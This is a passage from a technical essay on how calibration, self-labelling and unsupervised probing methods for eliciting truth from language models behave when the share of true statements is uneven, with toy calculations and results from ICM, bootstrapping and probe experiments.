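A perfect ranking reaches this limit, which is 60% at π = 0.9. Once the base rate passes 75%, even a perfect ranking with a forced split does worse than answering "True" every time. The errors also make "false" labels unreliable. At π = 0.9, only 10 of every 50 statements labeled false are actually false.

Batch calibration is somewhat gentler, because it uses the mean. Take an unbiased model that gives every true statement a probability of 0.9 and every false one 0.1. At π = 0.9 the batch average is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and dividing by the averages moves the cut-off to 0.82. The statements at 0.9 survive. But if one further claim scores 0.7, the method computes 0.7/0.82 = 0.85 for "True" and 0.3/0.18 = 1.67 for "False", so a claim that the model rightly considered probable becomes "False". (Averaging log-odds instead would put the cut-off at 0.85.)

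The damage therefore depends on how far the scores spread. The mean of two tight clusters always lies between them, while the median falls inside the larger one. In the earlier probe example, true statements average +2, false ones average −2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting the batch mean from those noisy scores has exactly the same effect as centring did. The last two columns below use those scores.

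| Base rate | Always the commoner answer | Forced 50/50 split, perfect ranking | Batch mean subtracted, noisy scores | No correction, noisy scores, no lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 70% | 70% | 80% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | 69.0% | 97.7% |
| 99% | 99% | 51% | 52.1% | 97.7% |

The last column generously assumes a prompt with no lean, but correcting a real lean can also do harm. If the prompt adds 1.6 to every score in a pool with a base rate of 90%, the uncorrected model is right 96.5% of the time, because a lean towards "True" does little harm when most statements are true. Batch calibration removes the lean, but it also subtracts another 1.6 that came from most of the statements being true, and accuracy falls to 69%. At this base rate, the correction helps only if the prompt leans towards "False" by more than 1.6.

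Small batches can also be skewed by chance, even when the whole pool is balanced. Zhou and colleagues found that about ten unlabelled examples were enough for good performance, and counted this as an advantage over a method that needed more than 500. But about a third of random batches of ten from a balanced pool contain at least seven true statements or at least seven false ones. Zhou and colleagues also offer a running average over successive batches, which reduces these chance skews but can't remove a skew that every batch shares.

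### Evidence from uneven data

Few studies have varied the base rate to measure its effect on these corrections. Some evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues' tests on two moderately uneven paraphrase datasets, MRPC and QQP. Roughly two-thirds of the sentence pairs in MRPC are paraphrases, and a little over a third in QQP. With the largest PaLM 2 model, batch calibration lowered accuracy from 73.2% to 70.4% on MRPC and from 82.6% to 79.6% on QQP. With the smallest model, it raised accuracy by 3.6 and 7.6 points. These results fit the arithmetic above if the smaller model leaned more strongly toward one answer, but two datasets and two models are too few to settle the matter.

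Zhou and colleagues also tried subtracting a multiple of the batch average, choosing the multiple with labelled examples. This improved accuracy over ordinary batch calibration by only one point on average, but on MRPC it raised accuracy from 68.6% to 74.3%. In the noisy-score example, the right multiple removes only the part of the batch average that comes from the prompt, and labels are one way to estimate the size of that part.

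Patel and colleagues ran a more recent test on balanced data, with 24 set-ups that combined two models, four datasets and three prompt styles. They counted a set-up as degenerate if it flagged more than 85% or fewer than 15% of the items. Eleven set-ups were degenerate without correction, 10 with contextual calibration and 12 with batch calibration. Batch calibration can leave answers this one-sided because it relies on the mean score, which guarantees an even split only if the scores are roughly symmetric. A few extreme scores can pull the mean far from the median. These corrections can therefore fail even at the base rate they were designed for.

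### A biased prompt or a mostly true batch?

If a model answers "True" to most of a batch, the prompt may be pushing it, or most of the statements may be true. In the noisy-score example the batch mean is

mean of s = b + 2(2π − 1)

where b is the prompt's lean. A mean of 1.6 fits a balanced batch with a lean of 1.6, a batch that is 90% true with no lean, and every mixture in between, such as a base rate of 70% with a lean of 0.8. The average output can't distinguish them. Batch calibration always attributes the whole mean to the prompt.

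Some recent work on image classifiers estimates how common each class is from the images being classified. *GRAFT* (2026) starts from the premise that a classifier used without training examples implicitly treats all classes as equally common. It estimates each class's share of the batch and adds the logarithm of that share to the class's score. *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2026) estimates the shares from a stream of images and blends them with a preset prior, so the user can decide how much weight to give the stream.

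When a batch produces many "True" answers, batch calibration raises the threshold for "True", while methods that estimate class shares lower it. For the claim scored 0.7, the model's odds are 7 to 3. If those odds assume equal classes and the base rate is really 90%, Bayes' rule multiplies them by nine, to 21 to 1, or a probability of about 95%. Batch calibration would label the same claim "False".

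Contextual calibration avoids the ambiguity, because "N/A" comes from no batch and has no base rate. But the model may not treat "N/A" as empty. Zhou and colleagues give an example from QNLI, a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question. With "N/A" in both places, the two texts match, which may make the model more likely to predict that one answers the other. The measured lean then partly reflects content. Contextual calibration lowered the smallest PaLM 2 model's accuracy on this task from 81.2% to 56.9%. Domain-context calibration, a variant that uses random words from the same kind of text, did only a little better, at 65.6%. Over all 13 tasks, contextual calibration lowered that model's average by about four points and raised the largest model's by about three.

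Another option is to measure the lean on a pool known to be balanced and apply the correction to the pool of interest. In the *RBCorr* (2026) experiments, however, the correction term seldom transferred between datasets, models or prompts. One could instead balance the batch by adding the negation of every claim, so that exactly half the statements are true. The average would then measure the lean if the prompt's lean is the same for affirmative and negated sentences. That is doubtful, given the evidence that models represent truth and polarity together.

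Prototypical calibration uses the full spread of the scores, which contains more information than their average. It fits two bell-shaped clusters to the model's outputs and puts the cut-off where a statement fits both equally well, so the clusters don't have to be the same size. Zhou and colleagues found its accuracy erratic. With the smallest model, it averaged 69.8% on QNLI, with a standard deviation of 17.7 points across different worked examples. With the largest model, it cut accuracy on yes-no reading questions from 90.0% to 64.4%.

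### The same assumption inside a training loss

Training can build in a balanced split as well. In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from labels that a weaker model produced. An added confidence loss encourages the strong model to keep its own answer where the two disagree, in the hope that it won't copy the weaker model's mistakes. Together, the two losses train the strong model towards the target

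(1 − α) × w + α × ŷ

where w is the weak model's probability of "True", α is a weight, and ŷ is the strong model's own prediction hardened to 1 or 0. The cut-off for hardening is the batch median, so ŷ is 1 for exactly half the batch.

At a base rate of 90%, at least 40% of the batch are true statements that get a ŷ of 0, even if the ranking is perfect. If the weak model correctly labels one of them as true (w = 1) and α is 0.75, the value used for the largest models, the target is 0.25. Training then pushes the strong model towards "False" on a statement that both models had right. This error is harder to undo than a misplaced cut-off because it changes the model.

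According to a footnote in the original description of the loss, one half was chosen because the classes are balanced, and on unbalanced data the share should be computed from the weak model's predictions. This helps only to the extent that the weak model labels the right share of statements true. If 90% of a batch is true, a weak model with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% labels 74% of it true, so 16% of the batch would still get the wrong hardened label.

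### Stating an uneven prior

A natural remedy for assuming that half the answers are true is to let the user state a different share. *OTTER* (Shin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) does this with optimal transport, a technique that matches two distributions while minimizing a sum over the matched pairs. Given a batch of items and a share for each class, the method assigns labels so that each class gets its share and the sum of the labels' negative log probabilities under the model is as small as possible.

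In the paper's example, a model gives two items probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 for class 2, so ordinary classification puts both in class 2. If each class must receive one item, the most probable assignment moves the first item to class 1. With only two classes, the method reduces to sorting. Calling an item true instead of false raises the total log-probability by the item's log-odds, so the most probable way to call a share σ of the batch true is to choose the items with the highest log-odds. Calibrated zero-shot sets σ = 0.5. For any σ, the accuracy limit is 1 − |π − σ|.

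Shin and colleagues also prove that, under label shift, their method gives the best possible predictions even when the class shares in the model's training data are unknown. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate for that training data and that the method is given the shares of labels an ideal classifier would assign. These differ from the true shares when the classes overlap. For example, suppose the scores of true and false statements average +0.5 and −0.5, with a noise standard deviation of 1, and 90% of statements are true. The best cut-off labels 99% of statements true and is right 90.1% of the time. Forcing the share labelled true to 90% lowers accuracy to 86.6%, which is worse than the 90% from answering "True" every time.

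When given the true shares, the method raised accuracy by an average of about 5 points over 17 image datasets and 15.5 points over four text datasets. The table covers the three text datasets with two classes, with BERT as the language model. The first and last columns of figures follow from the class ratios that Shin and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Always the commoner label | No correction | OTTER with true shares | Random labels in the true shares |
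|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 95.1% | 74.0% | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| CivilComments | 89.2% | 48.4% | 81.4% | 80.7% |
| Gender | 85.8% | 84.1% | 91.9% | 75.6% |

On the first two datasets, nearly all of the final accuracy could come from getting the proportions right. Assigning labels at random in those proportions would do almost as well, and always choosing the more common label would do better. The accuracy figures imply that the method found only about 15% of the rare class in each dataset. The correct prior helps most, however, when the model already ranks the items well. The method comfortably beats both baselines on Gender, and also on Amazon with a stronger text model, where accuracy rose from 72.3% to 97.0%.

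Shin and colleagues then gave the method wrong class shares, moving them step by step towards the rarest class. Accuracy generally fell in proportion to the error, as the limit above would suggest. An error towards the most common class could instead raise accuracy. On the Amazon reviews with BERT, giving that class a share of 100% would have produced 95.1% accuracy, more than the correct share did, but would have found no examples of the rare class.

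Estimated shares gave mixed results. Using ten labelled examples per class, Shin and colleagues estimated the Amazon shares to within 9 percentage points on average, and accuracy rose from 74.0% to 89.1%. For CivilComments, the average error was 37 points, and accuracy reached only 55.8%, compared with 81.4% using the true shares. On 13 of the 17 image datasets, correcting with estimated shares did worse than no correction.

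Language models tend to favour particular option letters in multiple-choice tests. When experimenters shuffle the options at random, each letter is equally likely to be right, so they can correct this bias by requiring equal shares of predictions for each letter, without having to estimate the shares. This correction raised Llama-2-7b's accuracy on a set of science questions from 36.0% to 45.5%.

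A softer approach treats the stated distribution as a preference. Kahana, Cohen and Hoshen (2022), in *Improving Zero-Shot Models with Label Distribution Priors*, train a small add-on to the image model CLIP with a loss in two parts:

loss = L_prior + α × L_labels

The first part penalises the gap between the stated class shares and the average prediction over a batch, and the second penalises departures from CLIP's original answers. The add-on can therefore miss the stated shares if matching them would require changing too many answers. With equal shares for all classes, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 89.7% on CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten classes, and from 57.6% to 60.4% on the much larger ImageNet.

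The softer constraint also does less when a large correction is needed. When Shin and colleagues ran this method on the Amazon reviews with the true shares, accuracy rose only from 74.0% to 74.9%. A bad prior can still make results worse than using no prior. Kahana and colleagues used CLIP to guess people's ages from photographs, and a prior centred on 33 cut its average error from 7.99 years to 5.73. A prior centred on 40 cut the error only to 7.14 years, and one centred on 45 raised it to 9.25.

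## How self-labelling amplifies an uneven mix of labels

Unlike the prompt corrections above, which adjust each answer once, self-labelling methods reuse the answers as examples or training labels for another round, so an error in the mix of labels can grow. Language models tend to give whichever label is more common among the examples in a prompt, as Zhao and colleagues found with GPT-3. If most of a model's first answers are "True", a prompt built from them pushes the next answers further towards "True", and those answers become the examples for the following round.

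How far this goes depends on how a method picks its examples and what constraints it puts on the labels.

### Internal Coherence Maximization, step by step

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), from Wen and colleagues, searches for a set of labels that fit together. It scores any proposed labelling D of a pool of statements in two parts. Mutual predictability measures how well a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others:

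P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled statements)

ICM computes each term by prompting the model with every other statement and its label, followed by the statement xᵢ, and measuring the probability that the model gives to the label yᵢ. The sum is high when the labels follow a single rule that the model can infer from the examples, such as "True" for correct arithmetic and "False" for incorrect arithmetic.

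The other part, logical consistency, comes from simple rules about which labels can go together. If one statement says that reply A is better than reply B and another says the reverse, they cannot both be true. I(D) counts the violations, and the total score is

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

where α is a weight that starts at 50. Wen and colleagues sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search rejected too many labels.

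Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. There are 16 ways to label these claims, but only four are consistent. In two of those four, the labels in both pairs follow the same concept, either harmlessness or its exact opposite. The consistency rules don't favour either one, so they rely on the model assigning a higher probability to the labelling that marks the claims favouring honesty and correct code as "True".

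For a pool of realistic size, nobody can score every labelling, so ICM searches:

1. Label eight randomly chosen statements at random, and repair any violations.
2. Pick a statement, with a strong preference for unlabelled ones that share a rule with statements already in the set. The search can also revisit a labelled statement, which lets it correct earlier mistakes.
3. Give the statement whichever label the model finds more probable, given all the current labels.
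4. Repair any violations this causes. For each clashing pair, try every permitted combination of labels and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the new labelling if the total score has risen. If it has fallen by an amount d, keep the labelling anyway with probability exp(−d/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on.

The search has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 at the start, and about a 6% chance by the hundredth step. Accepting such changes early helps it escape from poor labellings. The search takes two to four steps per statement on average. The final labels then serve as examples in a prompt or as training data for the model.

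Wen and colleagues deliberately start with a small set of labels. When they started with labels for the whole pool, either random or from the model's unaided predictions, the search often got stuck in a bad labelling. With no starting labels, accuracy was close to chance.

### Bootstrapped prompting

Shrivastava and colleagues tested which parts of ICM mattered and concluded that the most useful were the consistency rules and the reuse of predictions as examples. Bootstrapped few-shot prompting keeps only the reuse. The model first labels a random subset of the pool without examples. It then uses eight of those predictions as examples for labelling another subset, and up to 128 of the resulting labels as examples for the test questions.

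On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with candidate solutions to judge, prompts with random labels reached about 61% accuracy and prompts with correct labels about 68%. Bootstrapping needed two rounds to close much of that gap. More rounds added at most one or two points.

A variant keeps only the 64 most confident "True" labels and the 64 most confident "False" labels out of 512 labelled statements. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this improved the first round because the confident answers were much more accurate than the rest. After further rounds, it was little better than choosing at random.

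Both versions fill the prompt with equal numbers of "True" and "False" labels, so a lopsided set of predictions doesn't produce a lopsided prompt.

### What happens without the balancing

A toy model illustrates the feedback when a method uses its predictions in whatever mix they come. The numbers are invented. Suppose that true statements score +1 on average and false ones −1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and that 80% of the pool is true. If a share q of the previous round's labels were "True", the model now answers "True" above the cut-off

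c = −2(2q − 1)

The cut-off is 0 when the examples in the prompt are balanced and −2 when they are all labelled "True". The first round has no examples and uses a cut-off of 0.

| Round | Cut-off | Labelled "True" | False statements caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.5% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 2 | −0.82 | 85.8% | 57.2% | 88.7% |
| 3 | −1.43 | 92.7% | 33.3% | 86.1% |
| 4 | −1.71 | 95.0% | 23.9% | 84.5% |
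| Eventually | −1.83 | 95.7% | 20.3% | 83.9% |

Accuracy hardly changes between the first row and the last, while the share of false statements caught falls from 84% to 20%.

One round of feedback improves accuracy here. The most accurate cut-off for this pool is −0.69, because "True" is the better guess for a borderline statement when 80% of statements are true. The second round's cut-off is close to that value, but the loop has no criterion for stopping there.

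The cut-off formula makes a larger correction than Bayes' rule would. Replacing it with the Bayesian cut-off, −½ log(q/(1 − q)), slows the drift but doesn't prevent it. The loop then settles at 88% "True" and labels about half the false statements "False". The drift continues because each round counts the labels without accounting for their uncertainty. Even at the best cut-off, 84% of the statements are labelled "True", so the next round starts from a base rate that is already too high.

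The size of the drift depends on the strength of the pull. If the factor in the cut-off formula is 0.5 instead of 2, the share of "True" labels settles at 76%, and the loop still labels 77% of false statements "False". With a factor of 2, a pool that is only 55% true eventually gets 81% "True" labels, but the drift is slow. The share is 57% after two rounds and 70% after seven. Stopping after a couple of rounds, as Shrivastava and colleagues did, therefore gives some protection.

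A similar drift occurs in real training runs when image classifiers are trained on their own predictions, which is called pseudo-labelling. In *Leveraging Label Proportion Prior for Class-Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning*, Akiba, Matsuo and colleagues (2026) used versions of the image set CIFAR-10 in which the largest class was between 10 and 100 times the size of the smallest. A standard pseudo-labelling method came to predict the largest class too often and the smallest classes too rarely. To correct this, they added a penalty for any gap between the known class shares and the average prediction over a batch, much as Kahana and colleagues did with CLIP. Accuracy rose from 80.8% to 81.9% at an imbalance of 10 to 1, and from 71.1% to 72.8% at 100 to 1, and more images from the rarest class were pseudo-labelled correctly. The class shares came from a small labelled sample, which is not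 available in label-free elicitation. Akiba and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well if the labelled and unlabelled data have different distributions.

### The price of a balanced prompt

In the toy model, a prompt with equal numbers of each label keeps the cut-off at 0, so it never drifts. But at a base rate of 80%, 43% of the statements that the model labels "False" in the first round are true, so a random draw of 64 "False" examples would include about 28 mistakes. A random draw of 64 "True" examples would include about three.

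Selecting by confidence helps at this base rate, where only about 17% of the 64 lowest-scoring statements out of 512 are mislabelled. But at a base rate of 99%, a subset of 512 has around five false statements, so at least 59 of the 64 "False" examples must be wrong, however well the model ranks them. The examples can all be right only if each class makes up at least an eighth of the subset.

Wrong examples may matter less than one would expect. In Shrivastava and colleagues' tests, prompts with random labels closed 53–93% of the accuracy gap between no examples and many correct ones, presumably because the examples made the task and the answer format clear. On the preference data, a single example with a random label came within one point of prompts with correct labels. But the kind of error matters as well as the number. Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted correct labels until they were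 exactly as accurate as ICM's, and found that prompts with the corrupted labels did substantially worse than prompts with ICM's labels.

In a very skewed pool, nearly all the examples labelled "False" are true statements that the model finds implausible, and a model could learn from them to separate obvious truths from obscure ones. This is a guess, but it would fit the weak results that Canavan and colleagues got from bootstrapped prompting on the most skewed command sequences, where its AUROC never exceeded 0.75. They suggest rebalancing the training pool by getting rough labels from a weak classifier and resampling. Rebalancing is also limited when one class is nearly absent, and they caution that the rough labels could track features more prominent than truth.

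### Why one label for everything scores well

ICM does not balance its examples. Its objective can favour the extreme outcome of the feedback, in which every statement gets the same label.

Mutual predictability is a sum of logarithms of probabilities, so it cannot exceed zero. A labelling gets close to zero if the model can predict every label with near certainty from the others. When every example in the prompt is labelled "True", the obvious prediction for the next statement is "True", regardless of its content. Correct labels can score as high only if no statement is difficult for the model.

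Suppose a pool has 100 statements. If all are labelled correctly and the model predicts each label with probability 0.9, mutual predictability is 100 × log 0.9, or −10.5. If all are labelled "True" and the model predicts each label with probability 0.99, mutual predictability is −1.0. With α at 50, the total scores before any penalty are about −527 and −50.

At these settings, the consistency penalty is too small to prevent this. If the 100 statements form 50 opposing pairs, labelling them all "True" makes all 50 pairs inconsistent. The formula counts each inconsistent pair twice, so the penalty is 100, and the uniform labelling still scores higher, at −150 against −527. Wen and colleagues added the repair step because they noticed that maximising the score left many inconsistencies. The step forces each inconsistent pair into a permitted combination of labels, so the search cannot keep every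 label at "True".

They then removed logical consistency. On Alpaca, where the task is to judge which of two replies to a user is more helpful and harmless, the search almost always gave every example the same label. On TruthfulQA this happened only rarely, and accuracy fell moderately. One possible reason is that the model can predict the correct labels better on TruthfulQA, where ICM reached 91% accuracy, than on Alpaca, where it reached only 68%. If the model gives each correct label a probability of 0.65 instead of 0.9, the correct labels' mutual predictability in the example above drops from −10.5 to −43, and the uniform labelling outscores them by more.

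Exactly half the statements in the Alpaca pool are true, so collapse does not require a skewed base rate, but a skewed pool should make it easier. If 95 of 100 statements are true, changing only five of the correct labels makes every label "True", and each change makes the other labels easier to predict.

### The base rate inside the consistency rules

Consistency rules block collapse. They also restrict the share of statements that can be labelled "True", so they provide information about the base rate that does not come from the model.

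| Rule | Possible share of "True" |
|---|---|
| "A beats B" and "B beats A" have opposite labels | Exactly 1/2 |
| At most one of k different answers to a question is true | 0 to 1/k |
| No rule: isolated claims | 0 to 1 |

For comparisons, the rule fixes the base rate at one half, and the model only has to work out which half of the labels are "True". Wen and colleagues' most ambitious test used comparisons, so the base rate was already known. They used ICM to label 5,000 comparisons between replies, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Impressively, the assistant matched one trained with production-quality human labels on average, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower ones on maths and coding.

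With competing answers, the rule limits only the share labelled "True". At most one of four different answers to a maths problem can be right, so no more than a quarter can be "True". All four can be wrong, so labelling everything "False" doesn't break the rule. Shrivastava and colleagues' version allows for this. For each problem, it labels the answer with the highest truth score "True" if that score is above zero, and otherwise labels every answer "False". The share of "True" labels therefore still depends on where the zero point is set, and so on any bias in the prompt.

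The cap also rises when answers repeat. Solutions that give the same number share a label, so if nine out of ten solutions to a problem agree, up to 90% can be "True". A strong model produces this kind of pool. If each problem has only one solution, or each claim stands alone, there is nothing to compare. The rules therefore help least with the pools of separate claims whose base rate is hardest to know.

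TruthfulQA has a more serious complication. Wen and colleagues describe its rule as "two different answers cannot both be true". According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule actually used required two answers to a question to have the same label if their correct labels matched and opposite labels if they didn't. This leaks information about the correct labels. If a question has three correct answers and one wrong one, the rule leaves only two possibilities, 75% true or 25% true, and if the model recognises a single answer as absurd, that determines all four labels.

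Shrivastava and colleagues give an example in which the leak occurs even without an absurd answer. The question asks for the biggest European city that does not host a national government, and the candidate answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four have the same correct label, so the rule permits only "all true" or "all false". The answers contradict one another, which makes "all true" hard to predict and pushes the search towards "all false" without any knowledge of cities.

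The leak probably accounts for a modest part of ICM's success on TruthfulQA, because removing the consistency rules, which also removed the leak, lowered accuracy only moderately. Still, the leak means this part of the test was not label-free.

### How well ICM holds up

The main argument for ICM is its accuracy. Training on its labels gave 77.0% on GSM8K and 90.9% on TruthfulQA, compared with 78.1% and 92.0% for training on correct labels. On Alpaca it gave 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for ordinary human labels. Wen and colleagues found the results suspiciously good, so they reran the method on a copy of the data without labels. One team member also reproduced the findings on another model with separate code.

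When Wen and colleagues ran ICM with a smaller model on TruthfulQA and made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately. They credit the repeated revision of labels, which lets the search replace a few early mistakes. This is good evidence that a handful of early errors won't keep producing more. It is weaker evidence about base rates, because reversing the labels of a roughly balanced sample leaves it roughly balanced. A better test would start with eight "True" labels in a pool where most statements are true.

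Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing the method, even though they ran the official code with settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 statements. On a task about the gender of blog authors, accuracy reached about 65%, then fell to 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Stopping the search at peak accuracy would have given a better result, but finding the peak requires correct labels to measure accuracy against.

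The collapse on Alpaca probably didn't produce a single label for every example, since that would score 50% on paired comparisons. The search may have settled on some other concept that made the labels predictable. The failure therefore doesn't confirm the feedback in the toy model, but it is another case of a search moving away from good labels it had already found.

Longer training runs were unstable too. Shrivastava and colleagues repeatedly labelled 512 statements, trained the model on them, and used the updated model to label the next 512. With about 2,000 statements in total, this worked nearly as well as training on correct labels. With about 30,000, some versions fell to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Generating all the labels once, before training, avoided the collapse, which suggests that the loop between labelling and training caused it. But accuracy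 was no higher than with the smaller training set, whereas with correct labels the extra data raised accuracy by about ten points.

### What the model's prior contributes

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that when no labels are supplied, the information comes from the pretrained model. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as their joint log-probability under the model, with each answer predicted from the ones before it. ICM's mutual predictability is closely related, but predicts each answer from all the others. Bootstrapping approximates sampling a set of answers in proportion to its probability.

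Under this theory, self-labelling strengthens a tendency the model already has. It should work if the correct answers, taken together, are more coherent than a typical set of the model's answers. The model can still get some questions wrong, because agreement with the other answers can correct those errors. If the correct answers are not more coherent, the method may settle on answers that are coherent but false. Wen and colleagues tested ICM in a case where the model's prior could not help, by deciding that the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

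Where consistency rules do not determine the base rate of true statements, any information about it must come from the model's prior. Choosing the labels with the highest joint probability can then distort the mix of labels, even if the prior is good. Suppose a model gives each of 100 unrelated claims an 80% chance of being true, and 80 of them are. The model is perfectly calibrated, yet the most probable labelling is "True" for all 100, because changing any label to "False" replaces a factor of 0.8 in the joint probability with 0.2.

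Drawing labels at random from the model's probabilities would avoid this and give about 80 "True" labels. Qiu and colleagues use a setting β to move between the two approaches, raising each probability to the power β and rescaling. In the example, the share of "True" is 80% at β = 1, 94% at β = 2 and 98% at β = 3. High settings find the most coherent answers, but they warn that raising β too aggressively can lock the process into a narrow set of answers.

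Feedback can also amplify a minority pattern until it takes over. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly answered 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions, each time with its other answers in view. After 2,048 rounds, it was answering questions about photosynthesis in the style of the emotional ones. The researchers describe the set-up as lightly cherry-picked.

Qiu and colleagues' experiments on maths problems also collapsed in this way occasionally. To reduce these collapses, they drew each new answer with equal probability from the model given its latest answers or from the model given only the original prompt. In the toy model above, this mixture settles at 81% "True" labels and catches 63% of false statements. Without it, the toy model settles at 96% "True" and catches only 20%. The original prompt limits the drift because the feedback never changes it. For the same reason, if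 that prompt leans towards "True", half of every round's labels will carry the lean.

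## What happened when methods were trained on skewed data

There are reasons to expect centring, forced 50/50 splits and self-labelling to cause problems when the training pool is skewed. In early 2026 Canavan and colleagues tested this on real models, and they knew of no earlier work on class imbalance in label-free elicitation. They changed the share of true statements in the training pool, fitted each method to that pool, and measured how well its truth scores ranked a separate test set. Some skewed pools made the rankings worse, as expected, but one had no such effect, even though it should have left the probes with nothing to learn.

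### Methods, models and data

The models were the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Both date from 2024 and are much less capable than the models of late 2026. They had to judge each statement without writing out any reasoning first.

| Method | How it produces truth scores | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | Log-probability of one answer minus that of the other | Baseline |
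| Prompt with randomly labelled examples | The same, after the examples | Baseline |
| Bootstrapped prompt | The same, after examples that the model labelled in earlier rounds | Label-free |
| Prompt with correctly labelled examples | The same, after the examples | Ceiling |
| Random probe | Projection onto a random direction | Baseline |
| CCS and PCA probes | Projection onto a direction fitted to the unlabelled pool | Label-free |
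| Easy-task probe | Projection onto a direction fitted to labelled number comparisons | Uses easy labels |
| CCS plus easy task | One probe fitted to a weighted sum of both losses | Uses easy labels |
| Ensembles | Weighted sum of 128 or 256 random probes or principal components | Label-free or with easy labels, depending on the weights |
| Supervised probe | Projection onto a direction fitted to the pool with correct labels | Ceiling |

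The ceilings estimate how well a method could do with supervision. The easy-task probe learns from statements about which of two numbers is larger. The hope is that whatever separates true from false in those statements also does so in harder ones.

The maths data came from GSM8K, with one right and one wrong solution per question. Canavan and colleagues used only the 8-billion-parameter model with this data and varied the share of correct solutions in the training pool from 0% to 100%. The other dataset had 3,438 sequences of shell commands, with about two safe sequences for every malicious one. The researchers tested both models on it, with training pools that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe.

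Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapped prompting instead of ICM because it had produced labels of similar accuracy with much less compute. ICM runs the model once for every statement already in the labelled set each time it considers a label, so its total compute grows with the square of the pool's size. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours on four high-end processors to label 256 statements with the larger Llama model, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. Canavan and colleagues also left out every method that fine-tunes the model, so their experiments don't show how ICM, or repeated training on a model's own labels, would respond to a skewed pool.

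### Maths solutions: harm at only one end

CCS and PCA probes ranked the test solutions significantly worse when the training pool contained only correct solutions than when it was balanced. When the pool contained only incorrect solutions, they did as well as with the balanced pool or better. Canavan and colleagues add in their forum post that several methods did at least as well with almost no correct solutions as with an even mix.

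The simple model of centring predicts failure at both ends, as π approaches 0 or 1, because the variance due to truth, 16t²π(1 − π), falls to zero. Work on clustering also suggests that imbalance should hurt performance. In the simulations in *Kernelised covariance matrices, dimension reduction and imbalanced spectral clustering* (2026), PCA-based methods, with or without centring, needed much more widely separated groups than a newer method when group sizes were uneven, and their disadvantage grew with the imbalance. Neither argument gives a reason for the two ends to differ, so the explanation probably lies in the solutions themselves.

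If every solution in the pool is correct, every label is "True" and the supervised probe learns nothing from the labels. Let z be a solution's centred score. The standard training loss is then the average of log(1 + e^(−z)). Centred scores average zero and this function curves upwards, so the loss can't be lower than the function's value at zero, which is log 2. A probe that gives every solution a score of zero already achieves that, so any direction it has left when training stops depends on where it started. The same is true if every solution is wrong. At these two extremes, the supervised "ceiling" isn't an upper limit, because CCS and PCA can still learn from whatever varies within the pool.

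What varies among wrong solutions that would also separate wrong from right? One candidate, raised earlier, is how blatant the error is. The model's own mistakes could produce the same effect. A probe can only read what the model represents as true, so the base rate that matters in centring may be the share of solutions that the model takes to be right. Suppose the smaller Llama model accepts 90% of correct solutions and 50% of incorrect ones. (These figures are invented, but they imply 70% accuracy on a balanced pool, close to the 68% that Shrivastava and colleagues got from this model with correctly labelled examples.) Using those shares in the variance formula gives:

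| Training pool | Share the model takes to be right | Variance due to perceived truth |
|---|---|---|
| Only incorrect solutions | 50% | 4.00t² |
| Half correct | 70% | 3.36t² |
| Only correct solutions | 90% | 1.44t² |

This matches the observed pattern, including the slight advantage of the all-wrong pool over the balanced one. It also predicts that this advantage should disappear as models improve, because a stronger model that rejected 98% of wrong solutions would have a variance of only about 0.31t² on the all-wrong pool.

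Another possible explanation is that the probe may have learned a proxy for truth, such as tidiness. If wrong solutions range from tidy to incoherent while correct ones are nearly all tidy, a probe could learn tidiness from wrong solutions alone and still rank the test set well. It would fail on tidy, plausible mistakes, which are the ones people most need help with. Testing the probe on wrong solutions that match the correct ones in style would help distinguish this explanation from the others.

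Prompting methods may have held up simply because random labels already worked fairly well on this dataset. If bootstrapping balanced the labels in its prompts, as in Shrivastava and colleagues' version, half of them were wrong when the pool was one-sided, which is no worse than labeling at random.

### Command sequences: low scores even when balanced

The command sequences gave poorer results. With training pools that were 99% or 100% safe, no method had an AUROC above 0.75 except the easy-task probe, which reached 0.87 on the larger model. That probe never uses the pool, so the pool's mix can't affect its result. On the smaller model its AUROC was 0.67, less than the 0.75 that CCS reached after training on a balanced pool.

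The 0.87 score shows that the larger model's activations contain a direction that separates safe from malicious sequences fairly well. The label-free probes used the same model but didn't find that direction, so missing information in the model can't explain their low scores.

Imbalance can't fully explain the low scores either, because they were already low with the balanced pool. The forum post attributes them to prominent features unrelated to safety, such as length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, according to the paper's appendix, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because a feature that doesn't separate the classes can still account for much of the variation that a probe fits. The choice of layer may also have contributed. Canavan and colleagues read activations from the layer where CCS did best on ordinary maths data, and another layer might have suited commands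 better.

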